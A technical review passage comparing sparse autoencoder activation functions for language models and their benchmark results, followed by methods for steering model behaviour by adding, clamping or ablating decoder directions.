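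An AbsTopK autoencoder with n latents computes the same function as a particular TopK autoencoder with 2n latents. The second half of the TopK dictionary is a copy of the first, with every encoder direction, encoder bias and decoder column negated. The k largest of the 2n pre-activations are then the k largest absolute values of the original n. AbsTopK therefore has the larger dictionary without extra parameters, but this helps only if the decoder columns are useful in both directions.

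#### Tests of AbsTopK

Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Each autoencoder had 16 latents per input coordinate, and k ranged from 51 to 256, about a tenth of the number of input coordinates. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels.

They also ran six tests from SAEBench, a public set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. The table shows the results for layer 20 of Qwen3-4B. Higher is better for every score.

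| Test | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing knowledge of hazardous biology | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Avoiding feature absorption | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Removing a misleading cue from a classifier | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Disrupting one classifier and not the others | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Changing one attribute of an entity and not the others | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

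Over the eight layers and six tests, AbsTopK is ahead in 40 comparisons, tied in one and behind in seven, although they claim that it is better on every task. It wins at every layer only on the two classifier tests in the third and fourth rows. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2026 audit questioned the reliability of these two tests. Comparing AbsTopK with a TopK autoencoder of twice the width could show whether the benefit comes from the signs or from the larger number of available directions.

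Zhu and colleagues also steered the models towards refusing harmful requests. On layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised the score on the safety benchmark HarmBench from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for TopK. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and to 75.2 with TopK.

### A gated encoder with two thresholds

AbsTopK still gives every token the same number of latents. Wieciech and colleagues instead add signs to the gated encoder, where the count can vary. For each latent, they take the dot product t of the centred input with the decoder column and compute a gate value, αt + β, from two learned numbers. Two thresholds, δ⁺ and δ⁻, then determine the latent's state:

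- If the gate value is above δ⁺, the latent is on with a positive sign.
- If the gate value is below −δ⁻, the latent is on with a negative sign.
- Otherwise, the latent is off.

As in the original gated encoder, a separate path sets the size of the activation. For example, if α = 1, β = 0, both thresholds are 0.25 and the magnitude path returns t, dot products of 2, 0.1 and −2 give activations of 2, 0 and −2. The loss has the same three terms as the original, and the sparsity penalty applies to the amount by which the gate value passes either threshold.

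The second threshold is redundant. For example, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.2 give the same result as a single threshold of 0.3 on both sides if β is lowered by 0.1. Wieciech and colleagues recommend using a single threshold, which explained slightly more variance in their test (71.9% compared with 71.7%).

#### Half the width

If a fraction p of the features come in exactly opposite pairs, N features need only N(1 − p/2) signed latents. Wieciech and colleagues therefore compared signed autoencoders with 16,384 latents to ordinary gated ones with 32,768. They used three sites in the middle of Pythia-1B and three in SmolLM3-3B, with three random seeds and an L0 of 64. They also trained gated autoencoders with 16,384 latents. The table gives the signed result minus the gated one, in percentage points.

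| Model and site | Variance explained, gated with 32,768 | Dead latents, gated with 32,768 | Variance explained, gated with 16,384 | Dead latents, gated with 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP output | +1.6 | −73.5 | +1.7 | −47.6 |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | −0.8 | −34.9 | −0.8 | −26.2 |
| Pythia-1B, between layers | +0.05 | −54.3 | +0.01 | −1.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP output | +2.2 | −82.0 | +1.3 | −51.8 |
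| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | −0.7 | −62.2 | −0.6 | −56.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B, between layers | −0.1 | −41.3 | −0.2 | +10.2 |

The signed autoencoders reconstruct about as well as gated ones with twice as many latents, but this does not show that each signed latent replaces two gated ones, because most of the gated latents were dead at some sites. On Pythia-1B's MLP outputs, at settings where both designs preserved the model's predictions equally well, 73.2% of the gated latents were dead, compared with 0.4% of the signed ones. This left roughly 8,800 working latents in the gated dictionary and 16,300 in the signed one. With better remedies for dead latents, gated autoencoders might close much of the gap without signed activations.

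Signed latents don't guarantee a low dead rate either. An AbsTopK baseline had almost no dead latents on MLP outputs or between layers, but 50.2% were dead on Pythia-1B's attention outputs at k = 64. When Wieciech and colleagues trained the signed gated design between the layers of SmolLM3-3B at the full width of 32,768, some runs reconstructed the activations much worse than a constant would. Starting with small thresholds and resetting the thresholds of dead latents prevented this.

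### One explanation or two

A nonnegative latent needs one explanation, for the texts on which it fires. A signed latent is positive on some texts and negative on others, and one explanation covers both sets only if they are opposites, such as male and female. Otherwise the latent needs two explanations, like a polysemantic neuron, so halving the number of columns does not halve the work of interpreting them.

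The training loss partly discourages unrelated features from sharing a column. Two features at right angles that never occur together lose half of their squared length on average if they share one column, whereas exact opposites lose nothing. But when the dictionary is narrow, even a poor pairing may reduce the total error.

In a blinded audit by Wieciech and colleagues, judges could rarely name an opposition between the two sides of a latent. The share of latents that fired often enough on both sides to measure ranged from 4% to 77%, depending on the site and width, so latents that fire on both sides are often much more common than latents whose sides are nameable opposites. One latent in Pythia-1B, for example, contrasts an organisation called Parent Revolution with media owned by Rupert Murdoch.

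The judges also rarely found a nameable opposition in pairs of ordinary gated latents with nearly opposite columns, so the audit does not show that nonnegative latents would have separated real opposites more cleanly. Signed latents did have one advantage when the researchers intervened on the model, because increasing and decreasing a signed latent moved the model's behaviour in opposite ways, while a pair of opposite nonnegative latents did not work as a single control.

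## How the activation functions compare in tests

Papers that propose an activation function usually compare its sparsity and fidelity with those of earlier ones. Fidelity is how well the reconstruction preserves the original activation vector or the language model's predictions. Other tests measure what the latents are useful for, and the same functions do not always do best on them.

### Comparing whole curves

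Two autoencoders are hard to compare, because the one with more active latents usually reconstructs its inputs better whatever its activation function. Researchers therefore train several autoencoders of each type, varying λ for ReLU, gated and JumpReLU encoders and k for TopK and BatchTopK. They plot each autoencoder's average L0 against its fidelity and draw a curve through the points for each type. One type does better than another if it has higher fidelity at every L0. If the curves cross, which type is better depends on the L0.

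There are three common measures of fidelity. The first is the reconstruction error, usually as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation vector. The second is the added loss, which is how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original vector. The third, loss recovered, rescales the added loss. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define it as

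(H* − H_0) / (H_orig − H_0)

Here H_orig is the language model's normal loss, H* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation vector, and H_0 is its loss when the activation vector is set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The rescaling can make large differences look small. For two autoencoders on the small model Pythia-160M, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* lists added losses of 0.404 and 0.116, which correspond to 94.5% and 98.4% of the loss recovered. The second autoencoder adds 71% less loss than the first, but its score is only 3.9 percentage points higher.

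These measures can rank autoencoders differently. Reconstruction error counts every part of the activation vector equally, while added loss depends on the parts that affect the model's predictions. None of the three metrics measures whether the latents have clear meanings. The average L0 also doesn't show how activity is spread over the dictionary, since an L0 of 50 could come from 50 latents that fire on every token or from thousands that fire rarely.

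### Fidelity in the 2024 comparisons

Four papers from 2024 established the main alternatives to ReLU. In each, the researchers tested their own method against earlier ones.

| New function | Compared with | Language models | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | ReLU | A one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B | About 131,000 on Gemma-7B |
| TopK | ReLU, ProLU, gated | GPT-2 small | 32,768 for error, 131,072 for added loss |
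| JumpReLU | Gated, TopK | Gemma 2 9B | About 131,000 |
| BatchTopK | TopK, JumpReLU | GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B | 3,072 to 24,576 |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ReLU autoencoders 50% more latents to make up for the extra compute the gated design uses. The gated autoencoders still had better fidelity at any given L0 in every part of the models the researchers tested. In many places, the gated autoencoders recovered the same share of the loss with about half as many active latents. But ReLU autoencoders tend to have many weakly active latents, and the researchers thought removing these after training might close some of the gap.

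Gao and colleagues found that TopK had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU at the same L0, and that the difference grew with the width of the dictionary. TopK also had a lower error than ProLU, an earlier function with a learned threshold, and about the same error as the gated design. It had a lower added loss than all three. Even at the same reconstruction error, replacing GPT-2's activations with TopK reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less than using the other functions' reconstructions.

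*Jumping Ahead*, by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, compares JumpReLU, gated and TopK autoencoders, each trained on 8 billion tokens, at three positions in each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU consistently had better fidelity than the gated design. It matched TopK or did slightly better, and the paper calls it a mild improvement over existing methods. The published results cover only this language model, although preliminary experiments on Pythia models had similar outcomes.

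Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU at average L0 values of 16, 32 and 64. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK had lower error and lower added loss at all three values. On Gemma-2-2B, its error was again lower at all three, but its added loss was lower only at an L0 of 16. Training on only 1 billion tokens may have put JumpReLU at a disadvantage, since its original training method can need about twice as many.

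The four papers give good evidence that the newer functions have better fidelity than ReLU with an L1 penalty. The evidence for ranking the newer functions against each other is weaker, because the differences are smaller and researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the others.

### Interpretability in the same papers

Better fidelity could come at the cost of latents that are harder to understand, so two of the papers also asked people to rate latents. For the gated design, the raters saw 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B, half of them from ReLU autoencoders. They judged whether each latent had a clear explanation, answering no, maybe or yes, without knowing which design it came from. (For one part of the Gemma study, a technical problem meant that the raters were not fully blinded.)

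Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored the raters' answers as 0, 1 and 2. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), which is equivalent to about one latent in eight moving up one step. A test of whether gated latents were more interpretable gave p = 0.06, so the result is compatible with no difference. The raters were all either the paper's authors or their colleagues.

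The *Jumping Ahead* study used 81 autoencoders, 27 each of the gated, TopK and JumpReLU types, with L0 values near 20, 75 and 150. Five people each rated one latent from every autoencoder, for 405 ratings in all. The three types received similar ratings, but with 135 ratings per type, the study could easily miss a difference of less than about 12 percentage points in the share of latents that people find interpretable.

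Rajamanoharan and colleagues also ran an automated test on 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders. Google's model Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU latents than for gated ones, but scores varied much more within each type than the averages differed between the two types. Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same texts it had used to write the explanations, so the test does not show how well the explanations apply to new text.

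Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU by using short text patterns to predict when a latent fires. The patterns' recall (the share of activating tokens they predicted) was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, while their precision (the share of predictions that were correct) was only slightly lower. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious weak activations. Such patterns can describe only simple latents, so the result may not apply to abstract ones.

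### SAEBench

In a broader comparison in 2025, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. The types were ReLU, gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, BatchTopK with a Matryoshka loss, and p-annealing, a ReLU design whose sparsity penalty changes during training. They trained every autoencoder with the same library and the same amount of data from one layer of Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M.

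This makes the comparison more even than the earlier ones, though not fully independent. Neel Nanda, one of the authors, had also worked on the gated, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs. For the autoencoders with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the order by loss recovered at an L0 below 100 was:

1. BatchTopK
2. TopK
3. JumpReLU
4. Gated
5. Matryoshka BatchTopK
6. p-annealing
7. ReLU

Between L0 values of 100 and 500, the first five had nearly the same fidelity, while p-annealing and ReLU remained behind.

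#### Do better curves bring better results?

Karvonen and colleagues used seven other tests to check whether higher fidelity made the latents more useful. Several measure whether latents separate different concepts. One, RAVEL, changes the latents for a word such as "Paris" so that the language model places the city in Japan, then checks whether the model still associates it with the French language. Another measures feature absorption.

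ReLU had the worst fidelity and did worse than every other type on four of these tests: RAVEL, absorption, removing a misleading cue from a classifier, and disrupting one classifier without affecting others. It did about as well as the others at removing knowledge of hazardous biology. The widest ReLU autoencoders scored highest on the test of how well the best single latent detects a concept, but only at an L0 above 200.

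Among the newer types, fidelity predicted the other results poorly. The Matryoshka autoencoders ranked fifth in fidelity but did best on five of the eight tests, especially at L0 values from 40 to 200. They beat the other types by 30–40% on absorption and on removing a misleading cue. The gated design had better fidelity than p-annealing but consistently suffered more from absorption.

The Matryoshka and ordinary BatchTopK autoencoders use the same activation function but different training losses, so the clearest advantage in SAEBench came from changing the loss. A researcher who wants latents that keep concepts separate may gain more from the Matryoshka loss than from switching between TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

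#### How far the results generalise

The best L0 also differed from test to test. Scores on RAVEL and on disrupting a single classifier were highest at an L0 above 400, but people often found latents easier to understand at a low L0. Karvonen and colleagues suggest values between 50 and 150 as a compromise. They advise anyone testing a new design to train several autoencoders with L0 values between 20 and 200, because otherwise a difference in sparsity can be mistaken for an improvement in design.

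The 2026 audit cast doubt on the two classifier tests, and some scores are also noisy or cover few cases. All types of autoencoder scored within a narrow range in the test of single latents as concept detectors. The test of removing knowledge could use only one set of questions, because Gemma-2-2B did not answer the others well enough. Matryoshka autoencoders lost their advantage at removing a misleading cue on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the relevant concepts poorly.

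SAEBench trained its autoencoders on 500 million tokens, even fewer than Bussmann and colleagues used, so JumpReLU may not have reached its best results here either. On several tasks, simpler methods that do not use sparse autoencoders did better than all seven types.

### Words with several meanings

ReLU did better than the newer functions in one test. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, examined whether different latents respond to different meanings of the same word. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and in the other half it has different meanings. For example, one pair uses "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in one about the gap between someone's teeth.

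For each sentence, they found the latent with the highest activation on the word. The autoencoder is right if the strongest latent is the same for two uses with the same meaning and different for two uses with different meanings. The overall score, F1, combines two measures:

- Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same strongest latent.
- Precision is the share of pairs with the same strongest latent in which the word really has the same meaning.

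Minegishi and colleagues compared activation functions that they had not developed, so they had no method of their own to favour. On layer 4 of GPT-2 small, ReLU had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. They concluded that improving the trade-off between error and sparsity does not necessarily make the meanings of latents clearer.

However, the experiment is weak evidence for ReLU. The TopK autoencoders used k values of 384, 192 and 96, far above the usual range for a model with 768 coordinates, and recall improved as k fell. By default, the training data came from the same collection of sentences as the test, whereas researchers normally train on general text. The strongest latent may also represent something other than the word's meaning, such as its grammatical role. The paper's ranking is also inconsistent, because the caption of one appendix figure puts JumpReLU ahead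 of both ReLU and TopK.

Another problem with the F1 score is that it can rise when an autoencoder treats a word more uniformly, even if it separates the word's meanings less well. An autoencoder that ignores the context and always gives a word the same strongest latent has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. A public autoencoder for GPT-2 small scored only slightly higher, at 0.73, and public autoencoders for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B scored lower, at 0.59 and 0.60.

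### How much the shape still matters

All the functions so far have a shape that researchers chose in advance. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) instead learns the shape during training, which gives an estimate of how much fidelity the fixed shapes lose. The activation function is a ratio of two polynomials, with negative results set to zero:

r(t) = (a_0 + a_1 t + … + a_9 t⁹) / (1 + |b_1||t| + … + |b_8||t|⁸)

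The denominator is always at least 1, so the function never divides by zero. All latents share 18 coefficients, and two more learned numbers set the scale of the function's input and output.

Training starts from an existing autoencoder, with the coefficients set to reproduce its activation function exactly for ReLU and closely for the others. Because the latents share one function, they can't have different thresholds, so JumpReLU latents are first rescaled. The method divides each latent's pre-activation by its threshold and multiplies its decoder column by the same value, which gives every latent the same threshold without changing the reconstruction. It then trains the weights and the function together on about 20 million tokens while keeping L0 close to its original value.

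Some of the improvement could come from the extra training alone. To measure this, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* repeats the process with the activation function fixed, so only the encoder and decoder can change. The table gives the results for autoencoders with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, with squared errors multiplied by 100.

| Starting point | L0 | Error at the start | Error, fixed function | Error, learned function | Added loss, fixed | Added loss, learned |
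|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 | 0.358 | 0.187 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 0.118 | 0.116 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 | 0.120 | 0.105 |

Learning the ReLU autoencoder's activation function reduced the error by a third compared with extra training alone. The function started as ReLU and developed a smooth jump near zero, much like the sudden jump built into JumpReLU. The extra training replaced the L1 penalty with a target L0, but it hardly reduced the error when ReLU was kept fixed. This suggests that ReLU's lack of a separate threshold is a problem in itself, at least for an autoencoder already trained with an L1 penalty.

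For the JumpReLU autoencoder, the learned function reduced the error by only about 1.5% and the added loss by 0.002. Once the encoder has a threshold, the function's exact shape above it seems to matter little. These gains are a lower bound on what a different shape could achieve, because training was short and started from weights that suited JumpReLU. A new function might also need a different dictionary.

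The benefit depends somewhat on L0. In tests with three dictionary widths on Pythia-160M, the error reduction for JumpReLU stayed below 6% up to an L0 of about 320. At about 640, it was zero for the two narrower dictionaries and 50% for the widest, but only 1.7% of the latents in the original version of the widest autoencoder ever fired. For TopK with 4,096 latents, the reduction rose from 0.6% at an L0 of about 20 to 13.3% at about 640. These reductions include the effect of the extra training.

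The gains were less consistent on Gemma-2-2B, where the method reduced error in all 18 ReLU autoencoders but in only 27 of the 36 JumpReLU and TopK ones. The researchers were testing their own method, and they did not study whether it made the latents easier to interpret. In one check on Pythia-160M, classifiers that used all the latents were as accurate as before, at 93.7%.

### Training cost and choosing L0

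JumpReLU takes less compute to train than the gated design, which runs the decoder a second time, or TopK, which has to search for the largest pre-activations. That search takes a relatively large amount of compute in a wide dictionary. For the TopK autoencoders in *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used an approximate search, which was much faster and gave similar results.

Learning the activation function takes little compute if a trained autoencoder already exists. One run of the method in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* took about 4 to 25 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The method may need up to three more runs to bring L0 back to its original value, for a total of at most about an hour and a half.

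TopK and BatchTopK need no search for a suitable λ. To match L0 values of 16, 32 and 64 with JumpReLU, Bussmann and colleagues had to find the right penalties by trial and error. Each doubling of L0 required dividing the penalty by about 2.2 on GPT-2 small but by four or five on Gemma-2-2B, so settings from one model do not carry over to another. A penalty with a target L0, like those in the recent JumpReLU suites, avoids most of this trial and error.

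## Steering a model with a decoder direction

A sparse autoencoder can be used to change the larger model's behaviour as well as to describe its activations. Researchers call this steering, and the simplest version needs only one decoder column:

1. Choose a latent j for the property to strengthen or weaken.
2. Take its decoder direction v_j.
3. Run the language model up to the layer that the autoencoder reconstructs.
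4. Add αv_j to the activation vector there, where α is a number that the researcher sets.
5. Let the remaining layers process the changed vector and predict the next token.

Steering doesn't change the model's weights. The direction is usually added to the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output, so it reaches all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

One way to choose the latent is to compare texts that differ in a single property. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that represent a user being addressed. They compared, for example, first-person opinions ("I think the answer is A") with opinions attributed to a third person. They averaged each latent's activation over the model's responses, picked the latent with the largest difference between the two sets, and added α times its decoder column at every token.

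A dictionary describes only the layer it was trained on, so a decoder column may have a different effect at another layer. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) searches for the layer to steer by trying each column at several depths.

### Adding, clamping and ablating

Adding αv_j makes the same change at every token. Clamping sets the latent to a chosen value c, so the change depends on how active the latent already is. Ablating a latent means clamping it to zero. The table shows how much of v_j each method adds.

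| Activation before | Add, α = 3 | Clamp, c = 3 | Ablate, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 | −2 |
| 5 | +3 | −2 | −5 |

In the last row, clamping to 3 weakens the latent. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, tested a variant that changes the latent only when it is below the target, and found no significant difference from ordinary clamping. The two versions rarely differ if the target is higher than most natural activations.

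To clamp a latent, researchers encode the activation vector, replace f_j with c, decode, and add back the original reconstruction error. The reconstructions before and after the change are

x̂ = b_dec + f_j v_j + (contributions of the other latents)

x̂′ = b_dec + c v_j + (contributions of the other latents)

The bias and the other latents are the same in both, so x̂′ − x̂ = (c − f_j) v_j. The original error is x − x̂, and adding it to the new reconstruction gives

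x̂′ + (x − x̂) = x + (c − f_j) v_j

Clamping therefore changes the vector only along the decoder column v_j, and it needs the encoder just to compute f_j. When the latent is off on a token, f_j = 0, so clamping to c is the same as adding c v_j. The value c can be negative, although the encoder never outputs a negative activation.

Ablation removes only the amount the encoder measured. In the earlier shrinkage example, the input contained 2v_j, but the L1 penalty lowered the activation to 1.75. Ablating this latent leaves 0.25v_j in the vector, because that part was in the reconstruction error.

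### Leaving out the reconstruction error

If the error is not added back, the language model receives x̂′, which differs from x even when c equals f_j. A change in the model's output could then come from the clamp or from the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

In the earlier example with three latents, the input (2, 0) had the reconstruction (1.88, 0.84), with an activation of 1 on latent 1. Clamping this latent to 2 should add (1, 0) to the input and give (3, 0). If we don't add the reconstruction error back, the result is (2.88, 0.84), where the second coordinate has changed because of the missing error term rather than the clamp.

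Reconstruction error can do a lot of damage in a real model, as it did when Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on reconstructed activations. But when *Steering Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Control Dynamic Head Pruning in Vision Transformers* (2026) replaced an image model's activations with unedited reconstructions, accuracy fell by only 0.12%. Running the model on unedited reconstructions shows how much of a steering effect comes from the autoencoder rather than the edit. *Where Steering Signals Come From* avoids the problem by adding the decoder column directly to x.

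### Why the decoder column and not the encoder row

Adding a vector along the encoder row e_j, which detects the latent, to the activation vector also changes other features, because e_j has components that cancel interference from other latents. Among vectors of a fixed length, one along e_j still raises the latent's pre-activation the most.

The example with two overlapping decoder columns, v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0.8, 0.6), shows the difference. The encoder rows were e_1 = (1, −4/3) and e_2 = (0, 5/3). Adding a vector changes each latent's pre-activation by the dot product of that vector with the latent's encoder row.

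| Vector added | Change in latent 1 | Change in latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| v_1 | 1 | 0 |
| e_1 | 25/9 | −20/9 |

Adding v_1 changes only latent 1. Adding e_1 is the same as adding 25/9 of v_1 and subtracting 20/9 of v_2, so it strengthens the first feature but also weakens the second. If the input is v_2, adding e_1 lowers latent 2's pre-activation from 1 to −11/9, and ReLU sets the latent to 0.

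Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the same reason in more general terms. They describe the encoder as discriminative and the decoder as generative, and cite 2014 work on brain imaging by Haufe and colleagues, which showed that the weights of a good detector need not resemble the signal it detects. Adding an encoder row could also move the activation vector in directions where it rarely varies, producing vectors unlike any the model normally computes.

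#### Checking a clamp by encoding again

Suppose the input is v_2 = (0.8, 0.6) and the biases are zero. The encoder gives activations of 0 and 1. Clamping latent 1 to 3 adds 3v_1, so the new vector is (3.8, 0.6). Encoding it again gives

latent 1: 3.8 − (4/3)(0.6) = 3

latent 2: (5/3)(0.6) = 1

Latent 1 has the requested value and latent 2 is unchanged because this encoder separates the two columns perfectly. No encoder can do this for all the latents in an overcomplete dictionary. If the encoder is instead the decoder's transpose, the original activations are 0.8 and 1. Clamping latent 1 to 3 then adds 2.2v_1, and encoding the result gives 3 and 2.76. Latent 2 rises only because its encoder row overlaps with v_1.

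#### Clamping a projection instead of a latent

The word "clamping" has another meaning in some papers. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes a version that fixes the vector's component along the steering direction. For a column of length 1, it gives

x + (α − v_j · x) v_j

This formula subtracts the dot product v_j · x, whereas clamping a latent subtracts its activation f_j. For the input v_2, the dot product with v_1 is 0.8, even though latent 1 is off. Setting the component along v_1 to 3 gives (3, 0.6), for which the encoder computes an activation of only 2.2 for latent 1, because the other 0.8 of that component comes from v_2.

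Setting the component to zero likewise removes part of v_2, whereas ablating latent 1 leaves v_2 unchanged. Sun, Jun and colleagues used a related method to remove whole directions, changing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that its output had no component along the chosen direction.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

In the best-known case of steering with a sparse autoencoder, Templeton and colleagues (2024) chose a latent from their largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet. This autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream halfway through the model. Almost all of the latent's strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and some of its weaker ones were on similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

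*Scaling Monosemanticity* clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation in the training data, at every token, and added back the reconstruction error. The model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a post from the same week, reported that Claude's responses began to focus on the bridge when the company turned the latent up.

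Other latents had effects that matched the texts they fired on. Clamping a latent for code errors to a large positive value made the model produce an error message for correct code. Clamping it to a large negative value on buggy code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the bug.

The bridge experiment tests the latent far above its natural range. If the latent's maximum is m, clamping it to 10m adds 10m v_j at any token where it is off. The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* accepts that the latent corresponds to the bridge at very high activations, but points out that in Anthropic's own automated rating, the median text on which the latent fires was "irrelevant" to the bridge. The steering result therefore supports the label for strong activations but provides little evidence about weak ones.

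### How large α should be

Even when all the columns have the same length, the right value of α depends on the latent and the language model.

Steering strength can be measured in multiples of the latent's maximum activation. Templeton and colleagues typically tried clamp values between −10 and 10 times the maximum, and usually had to go beyond the observed range of activations to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed one latent at a time, while in ordinary text several related latents would be active together. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely.

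The steering coefficient α can also be measured in units of the activation vector's length. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) scale every decoder column to length 1 and choose the range of α from the average length of the model's activation vectors on their prompts.

| Model | Average length of activation vector | Range of α | Largest α as a share of the average |
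|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,577 | ±1,000 | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | ±400 | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | ±10 | 29% |

An α of 10 is at the end of the range for Llama but less than 1% of the average length for Qwen. Such differences between models may explain why *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) uses a strength of 5 for its LLaMA model and 100 for its Gemma model.

The average can also hide differences between tokens. On Qwen, the vectors of generated tokens had an average length of only about 840, less than the added vector's length of 1,000. If the two vectors are at right angles, their sum is about 55% longer than the original. The same calculation with the prompt average gives only 18%, but massive activations on a few prompt tokens may have raised the prompt average.

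A single scale α for all latents can be too weak for some and too strong for others. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) concluded that the scale should be set automatically for each vector. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 clamp values from 100 to 575 on Gemma-2-9B, generated 20 responses with each, and chose the best value for each latent. They scored the chosen value on a separate set of responses, because the best of 20 noisy scores would exaggerate the result.

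A larger α can change the kind of effect as well as its strength, so testing a single value can miss part of the pattern. One Qwen latent that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied fires on disclaimers such as "as an AI". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. At α = 500, a contemplative, philosophical voice replaced the disclaimer, although only a minority of the answers were fully coherent. At α = 1,000, no answers contained the disclaimer.

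### Which tokens to steer

The total effect also depends on how many tokens are steered. Templeton and colleagues steered every token, as did Jørgensen and Hansen, who included the special marker at the start of the text. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) steers only the tokens that the model generates, with α = 5. This leaves the model's processing of the prompt unchanged, whereas steering the prompt also affects later tokens through attention.

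Xie (2025) observed in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* that steering with a constant α often makes the model repeat a single word. To address this, Xie reduces α over the course of the response.

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) keep α fixed and steer only a limited share of the generated tokens. One of their methods takes the dot product of each token's activation vector with the desired direction and steers the tokens with the lowest values, because the others already align better with that direction. The table shows the perplexity of Gemma 2 2B's responses when they steered it away from toxic language, where lower values indicate more fluent text.

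| Tokens steered | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 23.0 |
| Half, chosen by lowest dot product | 24.5 |
| Half, chosen at random | 30.2 |
| All | 41.2 |

Another method also keeps a running average of how far recent tokens have been from the target, and steers more often when the text has drifted for a while. It steered about half of the tokens and achieved 89–92% of the full effect when the target was an emotion such as fear. In all of these experiments, Eshraghi and colleagues also corrected the activation vector to preserve its length and penalized repeated words. Steering every token might have done even more damage without these measures.

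### Combining several columns

A single column may cover only part of a behaviour, especially if a wide dictionary has split it among many latents. Because the decoder is linear, several latents can be clamped at once by adding up their separate changes:

x + Σ (c_j − f_j) v_j

Most recent methods instead build one fixed direction from several columns and add it to every steered token. Eshraghi and colleagues compare each latent's average activation on texts with and without the target behaviour. They add up the columns of the k latents with the largest differences and scale the sum to length 1:

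v = Σ v_j / ‖Σ v_j‖

The scaling keeps the total strength at α regardless of the number of columns, so each column contributes less as more are added. If the k columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, each is multiplied by α/√k, which is α/10 for 100 latents.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add unit-length decoder columns together without rescaling the sum. Their three main Qwen latents have pairwise cosines of −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, so the sum has length √(3 + 2 × 0.33), or about 1.91. An α of −500 therefore moves the activation vector by about 955, nearly as far as a single column would with an α of −1,000.

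This combined direction damaged text unrelated to the latents' labels. Recipes and instructions for changing a tyre stayed grammatical but had placeholders instead of content. Suppressing any one of the three latents at −500 left such texts intact, but that is a much smaller change. For a fairer comparison, the researchers added random directions that changed the vector's length and angle by the same amount as the combined direction. Placeholders appeared in 6 of 2,400 responses with the random directions, compared with 7 of 72 with the combined direction, so the size of the change alone does not explain the damage.

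#### Weighting the columns

When steering uses several decoder columns, they can have different weights. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes methods that weight each selected column by its latent's mean activation, and tests selections of 100 to 1,500 latents on Gemma-2-2B.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* shifts the latents by αw, where w is a list of differences in mean activation. It encodes the input, applies the shift, decodes, and adds back the reconstruction error. As with clamping, most of this cancels, and the result is

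x + α W_dec w

The same vector W_dec w is added to every input, so it can be computed once, without running the encoder again.

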